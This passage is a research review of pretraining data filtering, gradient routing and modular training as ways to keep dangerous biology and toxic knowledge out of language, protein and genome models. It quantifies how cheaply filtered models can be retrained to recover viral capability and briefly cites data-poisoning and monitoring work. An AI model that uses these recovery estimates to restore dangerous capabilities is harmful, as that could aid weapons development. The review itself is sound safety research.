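Suppose a memoir contains the sentence "The nurse had to insert the catheter twice, then went back to her crossword", and the classifier flags "insert the catheter". The researchers tried two ways of dealing with such a phrase. With loss masking, the model reads the phrase, but the training procedure ignores how well it predicted those words. In its simplest form, the loss is:

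loss = −(1/k) × Σ m(t) × log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Here m(t) is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other, and k is the number of unflagged tokens. The model isn't trained to predict "catheter", but it can still use the word to predict what follows, so it may learn something about what catheters are. Removal prevents this by also replacing each flagged token with a placeholder, though the rest of the sentence then makes less sense.

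Rathi and Radford compared token and document filtering by training models with 521 million parameters while removing between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less. The document classifier had the higher F1 score (0.941 on web documents), but removing a whole page also removes its harmless sentences, even when the page is classified correctly.

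The most striking figures in the paper are about computation. The researchers took the filtered model's loss on medical text and asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well:

slowdown = computation used for the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For a model with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. When models are trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, training computation grows with the square of model size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered one with 330 million parameters, and a 7,000-fold slowdown means that it does about as well as one with 20 million. The researchers trained no models that small, so they appear to have extrapolated the 7,000-fold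 figure from their trend line.

The slowdown increased with model size, which is encouraging for developers of larger models. But it applies to a model that continues to train on filtered text. Someone who wants to restore the knowledge can train the model directly on medical papers, so they wouldn't necessarily need 7,000 times as much computation.

Rathi and Radford also tested this, comparing filtering with RMU, a method meant to make a finished model unlearn a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many training tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many. In larger models, reversing filtering took further training equal to a smaller share of the original training, but RMU's protection weakened faster.

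The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced their biology scores and had no effect on their scores in other subjects. When asked common health questions, these models answered correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Some answers were fluent nonsense, such as the statement that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

### Teaching refusal without the knowledge

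A developer would prefer the model to decline such a question. This might be harder for a model with no knowledge of the subject, because it has to recognise what to refuse. Earlier studies found that models were worse at recognising toxic text when their pretraining data contained less of it.

Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The models trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without becoming noticeably more likely to refuse ordinary requests. The models trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

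The researchers think this is because the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A toxic sentence is harder to recognise because it usually consists of words that the model has often seen in harmless sentences. In support of this explanation, the filtered models could tell medical text from other text but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse only those in one branch of medicine.

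This result is encouraging for controlling capabilities and behaviour together. But it comes from one stand-in subject and fairly small models, and it seems to depend on token removal.

### Models of proteins and genomes

Biologists also use models that learn from biological sequences instead of text. A protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in a chain. A genome model does something similar with DNA. These models are useful for designing medicines, but they might also help someone design a dangerous virus. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, only 1.4% of specialised biological models have any safeguards, compared with 95% of frontier language models.

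As a precaution, the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out of the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* introduces BioRiskEval, a set of tests for whether such precautions last, and applies it to a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2.

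In the first test, the researchers trained the model further on some viruses and measured how well it predicted a related species they had left out. Within 50 steps, using less than one processor-hour, it predicted that species about as well as it predicted the harmless sequences from its original training. This worked only for close relatives. When the researchers left out a whole genus, the next larger group in the classification of viruses, 1,000 steps reduced perplexity by about 20% in one family, and 2,000 steps brought no significant improvement in another.

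In the second test, the model had to predict how mutations affect viral proteins. The researchers compared its ranking of the mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 0 when the rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. About 29 processor-hours of further training raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model trained on unfiltered data. The improvement is large relative to the starting score, but 0.164 is still a weak correlation.

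Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found only a modest recovery in Evo 2. They trained it further on the genomes of 110 viruses and tested it on 12 others. Median perplexity on those 12 fell from 3.83 to 3.55. Further training on viruses that infect only bacteria instead brought it to 3.73, and the difference between the two results was not statistically significant. On a prediction task about a virus the model had never seen, its score rose from chance, 0.5, to 0.59, compared with 0.8 for a specialised tool.

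Neither study could show how good Evo 2 would have been without filtering, because no unfiltered version exists. The October 2026 protein study solved this problem by training filtered and unfiltered models at matching sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. All of them used the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11%.

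Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and had almost no effect on their predictions for other proteins. The harm to viral predictions grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, correlation on the effects of viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but only 0.071 for the filtered ones. On proteins from other organisms, the filtered models improved with size almost as much as the unfiltered models.

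The effect was very uneven across virus families. Among families with enough test sequences, one accounted for about 77.5% of the 3-billion-parameter model's lost ability to predict viral sequences. The unfiltered models had predicted that family best. Stricter filtering brought limited gains. In models with 650 million parameters, removing about 42 times as many entries increased the loss on viral proteins by only about 60% more.

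The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing viral proteins, and the models caught up with the unfiltered ones at every size. The most expensive case took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. An H100, a processor commonly used to train AI models, can perform about 10¹⁵ such operations a second, and the researchers assumed that training would use 34% of that capacity. At most, then:

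24 × 10¹⁸ / (0.34 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 71,000 seconds, or about 20 hours

At four dollars an hour, this costs about 80 dollars. Retraining made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but the loss was much smaller than the gain on viral ones.

### Why text may be harder to relearn

The table compares the cost of further training in these experiments, at five dollars per processor-hour for the language model and four for the others.

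| Model | Processor-hours | Approximate cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 6.9 billion parameters | About 10 | $50 | Improved, but stayed below the unfiltered model, according to O'Brien |
| Protein model, 3 billion parameters | 12–20 | $47–79 | Matched the unfiltered model |
| Protein model, 650 million parameters | 3–4 | $14–15 | Matched the unfiltered model |
| Genome model, 7 billion parameters | 29 | $116 | Rose from 0.034 to 0.164 on mutation effects |

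Undoing the filtering costs a similar amount in both studies, even though O'Brien and colleagues describe filtering as durable in their language study and the protein researchers say it is not. They disagree partly because they judged filtering against different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with post-training safeguards that fail almost immediately, whereas the protein researchers asked whether someone with a small budget could undo it.

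The language model also received proportionally less further training, equal to about 0.06% of its original training tokens. The largest protein model needed between 0.25% and 0.4% to catch up, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Nobody has reported giving the language model a similar share of further training, after which it might catch up too.

The experiments also differed in the material used for further training. The protein researchers retrained their models on the sequences that their filter had removed. The language model's further training covered only about 150 million distinct tokens, each used twice, while the documents removed from its pretraining data contained about 42 billion tokens if they were of average length. Much of the removed text was harmless, so 42 billion greatly overstates what the model would have to relearn, but the protein models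 still got back a much more complete version of what they had missed.

Facts may also be harder to recover than patterns. Related viruses have similar sequences, so training a model on one can improve its predictions for another, as happened with Evo 2 within a genus. Text about one laboratory technique may not teach a language model much about another. But the protein study found limits to this kind of transfer even between sequences, since filtering out one family mostly affected predictions for that family. We can therefore only guess how much this difference explains the results.

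Language models may be more exposed in other ways. They can use a passage in the prompt and reason from related subjects, while the protein models in these experiments only predict sequences. Yet even the filtered 3-billion-parameter protein model closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on viral mutations after the researchers trained it on laboratory measurements from non-viral proteins, which the filter permits.

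Access to the data may matter as much as the kind of model. Most relevant protein sequences are public, and the cost estimate leaves out the work of finding and preparing them. Someone restoring a language model's knowledge would need a good collection of technical documents, which could be hard to assemble for some subjects. A filter protects a model better when the removed text is hard to get elsewhere.

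Restoring the 3-billion-parameter protein model took at least three times as much computation as restoring the 650-million-parameter one. If the cost grew in proportion to size, a model 100 times larger than the biggest one tested would cost less than 8,000 dollars to restore. This estimate is uncertain because it is an extrapolation from a few models, each of which the researchers trained only once.

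### What filtering costs legitimate biology

Knowledge that could help someone make a weapon can also be useful for making vaccines. Black and colleagues warn that limiting what genome models can do with viruses may hold back vaccine design, which has to move quickly in a pandemic. After the first two language-model studies, a dispute arose over how much useful biological knowledge a developer must give up.

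Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained publicly in 2026 why the company had not adopted filtering as its answer to chemical and biological weapons. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, posted the explanation on an online forum, where Kyle O'Brien replied, so the case against filtering in this exchange was mostly Wei's.

Wei agreed that a model without dangerous knowledge would be attractive, because no one could extract that knowledge with a clever prompt or by stealing the model's weights. But removing only text directly about such weapons had little effect on what the models could do, and broader filtering gave mixed results. He expected that a filter that made a real difference would have to remove a very wide range of biology and chemistry, and he doubted the extra safety would be worth the loss to science. He also thought filtering would become less useful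 as AI systems did more of their own research with search tools. Anthropic prefers classifiers that monitor requests and answers, because it can update them when people find new ways around them.

O'Brien welcomed the account but said it left out the evidence needed to judge it. He wanted to know how much ordinary biology knowledge the models had lost for a given reduction in dangerous ability, how sophisticated the filters were, and whether Anthropic had run all of these experiments or inferred some of the results from simpler ones. He also asked whether the company had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on nearby subjects. In his own work, adding general biology documents had prevented most of the damage to ordinary biology knowledge. His team's models scored near chance on dangerous questions without a notable loss in high-school and college biology.

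When O'Brien and colleagues measured harmless biological knowledge, they left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with the dangerous questions. This makes sense for testing whether a filter is selective, but it means their results don't measure how much usefulness a filtered model would lose for a virologist, who is much more likely than a college student to notice the missing knowledge.

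Anthropic's published experiment doesn't settle the matter either. It found no significant harm to ordinary science at the chosen threshold, but the filter removed only a third of a small amount of dangerous knowledge. A stricter filter might have removed more and also done more harm, as Wei argued, so the result is consistent with both positions.

O'Brien suggested that a company could avoid much of the tradeoff by pretraining one model on filtered data and then making two versions of it. Most people would use the version without the dangerous knowledge. The company would train the other on the removed text and offer it only to registered biologists and similar users. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because a developer that wants versions with different knowledge must train them separately, at great expense. O'Brien's plan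 would avoid most of that expense, since both versions would share their pretraining. Anthropic is studying another solution, in which a model keeps each sensitive subject in a part that the company can remove.

The plan depends on filtered models being able to relearn a subject. The protein experiments suggest that they can do so with little training, which would help a company that wants to serve biologists. If the model's weights are open, anyone with the right data could retrain it just as easily.

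Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the two men had different models in mind. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private and can monitor its use. Filtering would add little if that monitoring worked perfectly, and it cannot replace monitoring if a model can look up dangerous facts online. Developers of open-weight models can't rely on monitoring, and O'Brien argued that for them even an imperfect filter may be worth some loss of biology knowledge.

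Anthropic also acknowledges that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. In those cases, a more accurate filter would not remove the tradeoff, and the developer would have to decide how much legitimate biology knowledge the model should lose.

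## What filters miss, and training methods that tolerate their mistakes

Wei and O'Brien disagreed mainly about how much useful biology a filter removes. A filter also misses some dangerous text, and in a modern training set even a small missed fraction is a lot of text. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 10 billion, concern the target subject. A filter with 95% recall catches 9.5 billion of these and misses 500 million. If its precision is 20%, it flags 47.5 billion tokens, 38 billion of them harmless.

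Those 38 billion tokens are less than 0.4% of the dataset, but most of them probably come from neighbouring subjects, so ordinary biology could lose a much larger share of its text. The 500 million missed tokens exceed the 305 million with which O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore their filtered models' knowledge. A model would probably learn less from tokens scattered through a long training run than from the same number presented together, but we can't assume it would learn nothing.

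These error rates are plausible. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) put the precision of O'Brien and colleagues' biology classifier at 44% at 98% recall. With the same precision and recall in the example, it would miss 200 million target tokens and discard about 12.5 billion harmless ones.

### Larger models and weaker classifiers

Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so they may learn more from the same leftover text. Shilov and colleagues support this worry by citing work by Souly and colleagues on data poisoning, in which someone plants documents in a training set to change a model's behaviour. The number of planted documents needed stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of text that a filter misses, larger training runs need better filters. Tripling the dataset in the example to 30 trillion tokens would triple the missed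 text to 1.5 billion tokens, and the developer would have to raise recall from 95% to 98.3% to bring it back to 500 million. The comparison may not hold, however, because an attacker writes poisoned documents to have an effect, whereas missed pages about virology may be repetitive or shallow.

In measurements so far, filtering has had a greater effect on larger models, which fell further behind unfiltered ones in Rathi and Radford's study. But the filtered models still got better at medical text as they grew, though more slowly than unfiltered ones, and someone worried about misuse cares about what a model can do. The researchers also warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

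They also measured the effect of labelling mistakes by flipping a random share of their classifier's labels. If the classifier's accuracy is a and the researchers flip a share r, the new error rate is:

error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

Their best classifier was 89% accurate, so flipping one label in ten raised the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, but further mistakes mattered less once the error rate was high.

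Rathi and Radford argue that a developer can make up for a weak classifier by lowering its threshold. The filter then removes nearly all of the target text along with a lot of harmless text, but a big enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains. In the example, a threshold that gave 99.5% recall and 5% precision would leave only 50 million target tokens and discard 189 billion harmless ones, which is under 2% of the dataset.

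To test this, the researchers trained models with up to 521 million parameters on data filtered at various thresholds. In large enough models, stricter filtering gave a better balance between removing medical ability and preserving general ability, but it also made models somewhat worse at everything. The researchers varied the threshold of their best classifier, so the experiment is more direct evidence for strict filtering than for the claim that strict filtering can make up for a bad classifier. The argument also depends on large models learning efficiently from little text, which would also help them learn from target text the filter missed.

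Poor labels for training the classifier were less of a problem, at least for classifiers that judge single tokens. The researchers trained one of these on labels from a much weaker classifier, and it became more accurate than this teacher. A classifier for whole documents, trained the same way, was worse than its teacher.

### Facts that no document states

Even a filter with perfect recall could fail if the model works out a fact that no document states. To test whether models can do this, Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. One distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle around the known one, but three are usually enough to locate it. Together, the statements fit only Paris.

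The researchers hid five cities in this way and gave the models 5,045 statements about each. They added noise to the distances so that the models couldn't just match figures they remembered. When asked which city a label stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. They could also use what they had inferred. Given a choice between the local food and dishes from neighbouring countries, they assigned an average probability of 57% to the right answer.

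In another task, each training example showed the result of a single coin flip. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. After training, 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models gave probabilities that let the researchers identify which coin each model had seen.

The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 could often write down a simple arithmetic function after seeing only inputs and outputs, but it failed on some more complicated functions and did poorly when the examples came from two functions mixed together. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks that the researchers gave both models, which suggests that the ability improves with scale, though the models may also differ in other ways.

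All of these tasks are much easier than working out hard technical knowledge. The model already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to connect a label to it. A model that had never read about a laboratory method would have to work it out from text about other things, and would probably have to get many details right at once. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage anything this complex. Today's models are far more capable, so that judgement may no longer hold.

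Several later experiments concern behaviour or identity rather than technical facts. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models trained to pick risky options could afterwards describe themselves as risky, although no training example had described them that way. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a model that learned to give 19th-century bird names and then generally behaved as if it lived in that century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies models that use facts from earlier training text to interpret examples they see later. These results make it more plausible that models combine scattered evidence, but they don't show that a model can rebuild a field of science missing from its training data.

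Models that reason at length before answering might do better, because they can assemble the pieces one step at a time. Rathi and Radford see this as an advantage for developers who can monitor their models. A model that has to work out a dangerous method in writing gives a monitoring system much more to detect than one that remembers it.

### Routing what the model learns

A document that a filter misses does so much damage because training on it can change every parameter. Researchers have therefore tried training the model on the target text while controlling which parts of the model store the knowledge, so that they can delete that knowledge afterwards.

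Ordinary training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that parameter would affect the loss. Gradient routing adds a mask m, which depends on the text the model is reading:

change in parameter = −(step size) × m × gradient

In the simplest version, m is 1 for parameters that the text may update and 0 for the rest. All parameters can still take part in predicting the next token, so the restricted ones contribute what they already encode without being changed by the text.

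Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Gradient Routing*. They added spare neurons, which are small computing units, to some of a language model's layers. During training, they directed what the model learned from selected target words toward the spare neurons. They then deleted those neurons and trained the model briefly on harmless text to repair the damage.

The researchers tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They targeted every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of the total. With complete labels, filtering was the most durable method. When some of the forest stories had no label, gradient routing removed more of the knowledge than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at the other stories, and the harm grew as the researchers routed more text.

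A larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters, showed that the first version of the method was rough. The researchers routed only 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to a small set of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages, so the deletion at first hurt general ability more than it hurt knowledge of virology. After 32 steps of repair on ordinary text and up to 20 steps of retraining on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before on virology text but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text. The increase on virology text barely changed when the researchers left the 20 routed terms out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those terms.

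### Why unlabelled text goes to the same place

This is possible because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. The designated neurons first learn something useful about the subject from labelled text. When the model later trains on an unlabelled document on that subject, these neurons already help it predict the next word, so the rest of the model has less error to correct and learns less.

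A toy calculation, which does not come from any of these papers, makes the mechanism clearer. Suppose a model must learn a quantity y, which it predicts by adding two parameters, a in the designated part and b in the general part. Both start at zero, and the loss is (y − a − b)². Every update moves a parameter in proportion to the remaining error, y − a − b. Labelled target text updates only a, while unlabelled target text updates both. If a share u of the target text is unlabelled, and it is spread evenly through training, b moves u times as far as a. By the time the error reaches zero:

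b = y × u / (1 + u)

If 5% of the target text is unlabelled, b ends up at about 4.8% of y, which is all the model has left once the developer deletes a. With filtering, there is no a to reduce the error, so b reaches the whole of y with enough training on the missed 5%. A real network can divide up what it learns in far more ways, so the formula illustrates the mechanism but cannot predict how much leaks.

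Absorption also occurred in an experiment with even narrower labels. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model and routed only the word "California" to one position in the model's internal signal. After training, the words most closely associated with that position included "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas", which they had not routed there. Absorption helps when a developer can label only part of a subject, but deleting the part of the model that holds it may also remove harmless related knowledge.

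### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues refined the method and called their version selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of every layer for the target subject, such as 64 of its 2,048 neurons and one of its 32 attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens). A classifier then sorts the text into three groups, and a text's group determines which parameters it updates.

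| Text | Parameters used for prediction | Reserved parameters | General parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target text | All | Learn | Do not learn |
| Labelled as harmless | General only | Do not learn | Learn |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | All | Learn | Learn |

Switching off the reserved parameters for harmless text teaches the model to work without them, so the developer can later delete them, by setting them all to zero, with less damage. Having a group for uncertain text also reduces the need to choose a single threshold. In the opening example, a developer could label only the clearest target documents and leave the doubtful ones unlabelled, and the model would still learn from most of the 38 billion harmless tokens.

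The researchers first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model that learned from children's stories in English and Spanish. They withheld the labels from some of the Spanish text and measured how much Spanish the model still knew after the deletion. For comparison, they trained ordinary models on all the English and various small amounts of Spanish. Leakage is then:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens

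In one run, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. By this definition, leakage under filtering is always 100%, because the model learns from missed text in the ordinary way. For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models. If a rate of 2% applied to the 500 million missed tokens in the example, the model would learn as much from them as it would from 10 million under filtering. Applying that rate is a big assumption, since telling Spanish from English is much easier than telling dangerous biology from ordinary biology.

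The method also slowed the model's progress in English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model's final English loss was about the same as a filtered model's 80% of the way through training. Even so, at any given level of English ability, it was worse at Spanish than the filtered model.

To test whether absorption explained the result, the researchers measured how much unlabelled text changed each part of the model. Spanish text changed the reserved parameters much more than English text did, which fits that explanation. But the general parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size alone can't explain why leakage was so low.

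In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. They compared their method with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. The model trained with their method was worse at biology than either filtered model. On the neighbouring subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one. The loss of general knowledge was equivalent to training with 5% or 6% less computation.

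The model trained with selective gradient masking had to be retrained on 92 million biology tokens to match an unfiltered one. The strictly filtered model also needed 92 million, and the weakly filtered one needed 85 million. A model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that Rathi and Radford also tested, needed only 13 million. Selective gradient masking therefore resisted retraining about as well as filtering did. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, because models this small can't answer questions about dangerous subjects well enough to test. They also expect that, as with filtering, a user could get around their method by supplying the missing facts in a prompt.

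### GRAM and removable modules

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to produce several versions of a model in one training run, instead of training a separate filtered model for each group of customers.

GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of a model. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses its general parameters, the virology module, and no other modules. Training always updates the virology module, but it updates the general parameters on only some of these papers, a fraction the developer sets. On ordinary text, training updates the general parameters and occasionally switches on and updates a randomly chosen module too, so that the model works well with or without it.

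Deleting the virology module leaves a model that resembles one trained without virology papers. The resemblance depends on how often the general parameters learned from those papers. The researchers measured this with a compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary one trained on everything:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to reach the same loss / its total training

A ratio of 1 means the model predicts a subject as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 means it predicts the subject as well as that model did halfway through training. On a collection of children's stories, never letting the general parameters learn from sensitive topics gave a ratio of 0.69 on deleted topics and 0.90 on ordinary ones. Always letting them learn from sensitive topics raised the ratios to 0.89 and 0.97, so the developer has to trade cleaner removal against a better general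 model.

The next table compares GRAM with filtering in two experiments. "Removed subjects" are those whose modules the researchers deleted, so a lower ratio is better for those subjects.

| Experiment | Measure | GRAM | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 million parameters, all text labelled | General text | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| | Subjects kept | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| | Removed subjects | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| | Removed subjects after retraining | 0.86 | 0.87 |
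| 400 million parameters, half of the text labelled | General text | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| | Removed subjects | 0.60 | 0.85 |

With complete labels, the two methods gave almost the same result. Roland and colleagues found this too in an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, each trained on about 40 million tokens. GRAM produced five versions of this model with the training compute of one. The four modules can be active in 16 combinations. The model kept its knowledge of virology when all four were active, although it had never trained that way.

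Training one model on filtered data and then using LoRA to add each sensitive subject separately is simpler than GRAM and did equally well in the main comparison. This is close to O'Brien's proposal for a filtered public model and a retrained version for biologists. GRAM was better at combining several subjects and at coping with missing labels, so a developer with reliable labels who needs only one subject at a time may have little reason to choose it.

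Missing labels made the biggest difference. When half of the text was unlabelled, filtering treated that half as harmless, and the filtered model predicted the sensitive subjects as well as an ordinary model did after 85% of its training. With GRAM, unlabelled text updated the general parameters and every module, but after deletion the model predicted those subjects only as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Losing half of the labels is a severe test, and GRAM's advantage might be smaller for a developer whose classifier finds 95% of the target text.

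The researchers also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with complete labels. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size, and both methods fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects as the models got larger. Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and at 5 billion parameters GRAM gave an odd result on the subject it was meant to keep, which they attribute to its settings.

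The retraining test was mild. For each subject, the researchers used about 500,000 tokens, repeated up to 200 times, which is still far less text than O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more text or computation could recover some of the knowledge, just as with a filtered model. A developer would have to delete the modules before releasing open weights, since anyone who downloaded the weights could switch the modules on.

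GRAM is still a research method. Roland and colleagues, who developed it at the company AE Studio with Anthropic, say Anthropic has not used it in its production models. They don't yet know how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant, or whether post-training would weaken the separation between modules. Deleting a module also can't remove what the general parameters have learned from ordinary science, or what the model can infer from it.

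It is also unclear how well absorption works with the mistakes real classifiers make. In the half-labelled GRAM test, and in the tests with Spanish and forest stories, the researchers withheld labels at random, so the unlabelled text was much like the labelled text. A real classifier tends to miss unusual documents, such as a forum post in slang or a method described without the standard terms, and the reserved parameters may absorb these documents least well. The Wikipedia experiment is closer to real conditions, because some biology was scattered through articles on other subjects and the researchers did not arrange the errors. But those articles all share an encyclopedic style, while a web crawl is far more varied.

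## Using training data to shape a model's behaviour

The methods described so far all target text on a particular subject. A classifier can find most papers on virology because they share a vocabulary, but deceit and cruelty are harder to filter out because they have no vocabulary of their own. A novel about a swindler, a news report on a fraud trial and a bank's warning to its customers all describe lying, and a filter aimed at lying could easily delete all three.

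A model may also need to know about bad conduct to avoid it. An assistant can't tell a customer that an email is a scam unless it knows how scams work. It can't decline to write a racist joke unless it can tell that the joke is racist, which is hard when the joke contains no slur. Rathi and Radford's token filtering made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions, but it may not do the same for insults, because they often lack the distinctive words that medicine has.

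Most experiments on this problem concern toxic text, meaning insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on groups of people, because classifiers can score it automatically.

### What toxicity filters take away

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, changing one property of the data at a time. They measured toxicity with Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text from 0 to 1. Starting from a version of C4 that had not been filtered with its usual list of forbidden words, they removed every document that scored above a threshold. This left 98% of the text at a threshold of 0.95 and 61% at 0.3.

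The researchers then gave the models prompts likely to draw out offensive text and measured how often the continuations were toxic. They also fine-tuned each model on the same labelled examples and tested how well it could tell toxic statements from harmless ones. The heavily filtered models wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying it. The models best at identifying it were trained on data filtered in the opposite way, with the 8% of documents that had the lowest toxicity scores deleted. Fine-tuning did not make up for what the filter had removed.

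Filtering also lowered scores on questions unrelated to toxicity. The average score on a large set of question-answering tests fell by 2.0% at a threshold of 0.5, which kept 76% of the text, and by 2.7% at 0.3. Longpre and colleagues point out that losing so much text may be partly responsible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a quality filter that kept 73% of the same dataset raised the average by 1.2%. A model trained on a random 76% of the data would have given a fairer comparison.

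Toxic text is often high-quality in other respects. In the Pile, another public dataset, books had the most profane and sexual content and also scored high for quality. Leaving books out reduced toxic output but made the model worse at identifying toxicity and answering questions. Quality filters, which nearly every developer uses, made models produce more toxic text, so they counteract toxicity filters when a developer uses both.

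### Adding toxic text on purpose

Few people use a model straight after pretraining, so Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether toxic training text makes a model easier to correct afterwards. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, on roughly 20 billion tokens of clean text from C4. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive discussion, in steps of 5% up to a quarter of the data. They kept the amount of clean text the same and trained each version twice.

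They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The simplest was a prompt asking for respectful answers. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, preference training and steering. Steering changes a model's internal activity while it generates text. Researchers find a direction in that activity that distinguishes toxic from harmless text, then push the activity toward the harmless end.

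The table shows average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for continuations of prompts from two public collections, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts.

| Correction | Toxigen, clean data | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean data | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
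| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without correction, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained on clean data. After every correction in the table, it was less toxic than the clean-data model. The difference was small for supervised fine-tuning and large for preference training and steering. The benefit peaked when 4chan made up about 10% of the data, or slightly more in some tests, and shrank at higher proportions.

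The last row overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because strong steering damaged that model more. Its loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.62 to 3.23 (perplexity from about 14 to 25), while the strongly steered clean model had a loss of 2.88. At medium strength, the 4chan model had a similar loss of 2.85. At that strength it scored 8.2 on Toxigen, still far below the clean model's 19.8, but 14.3 on Real Toxicity Prompts, slightly above the clean model's 13.3. Weak steering is better evidence for the method, because it reduced toxicity a great deal and raised the loss only to 2.65.

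Li and colleagues explain the result by how a model stores concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that stand for them overlap. If v is the direction for toxicity and each direction has length 1, the paper measures its entanglement as the largest overlap with any other concept's direction u:

entanglement = max |v · u|

Suppose a developer suppresses toxicity by subtracting 10v from the model's activity. This changes the activity along u by −10(v · u), so an overlap of 0.8 shifts the other concept by 8, and an overlap of 0.3 shifts it by only 3. The less the direction for toxicity overlaps with other directions, the more a developer can subtract along it without harming anything else.

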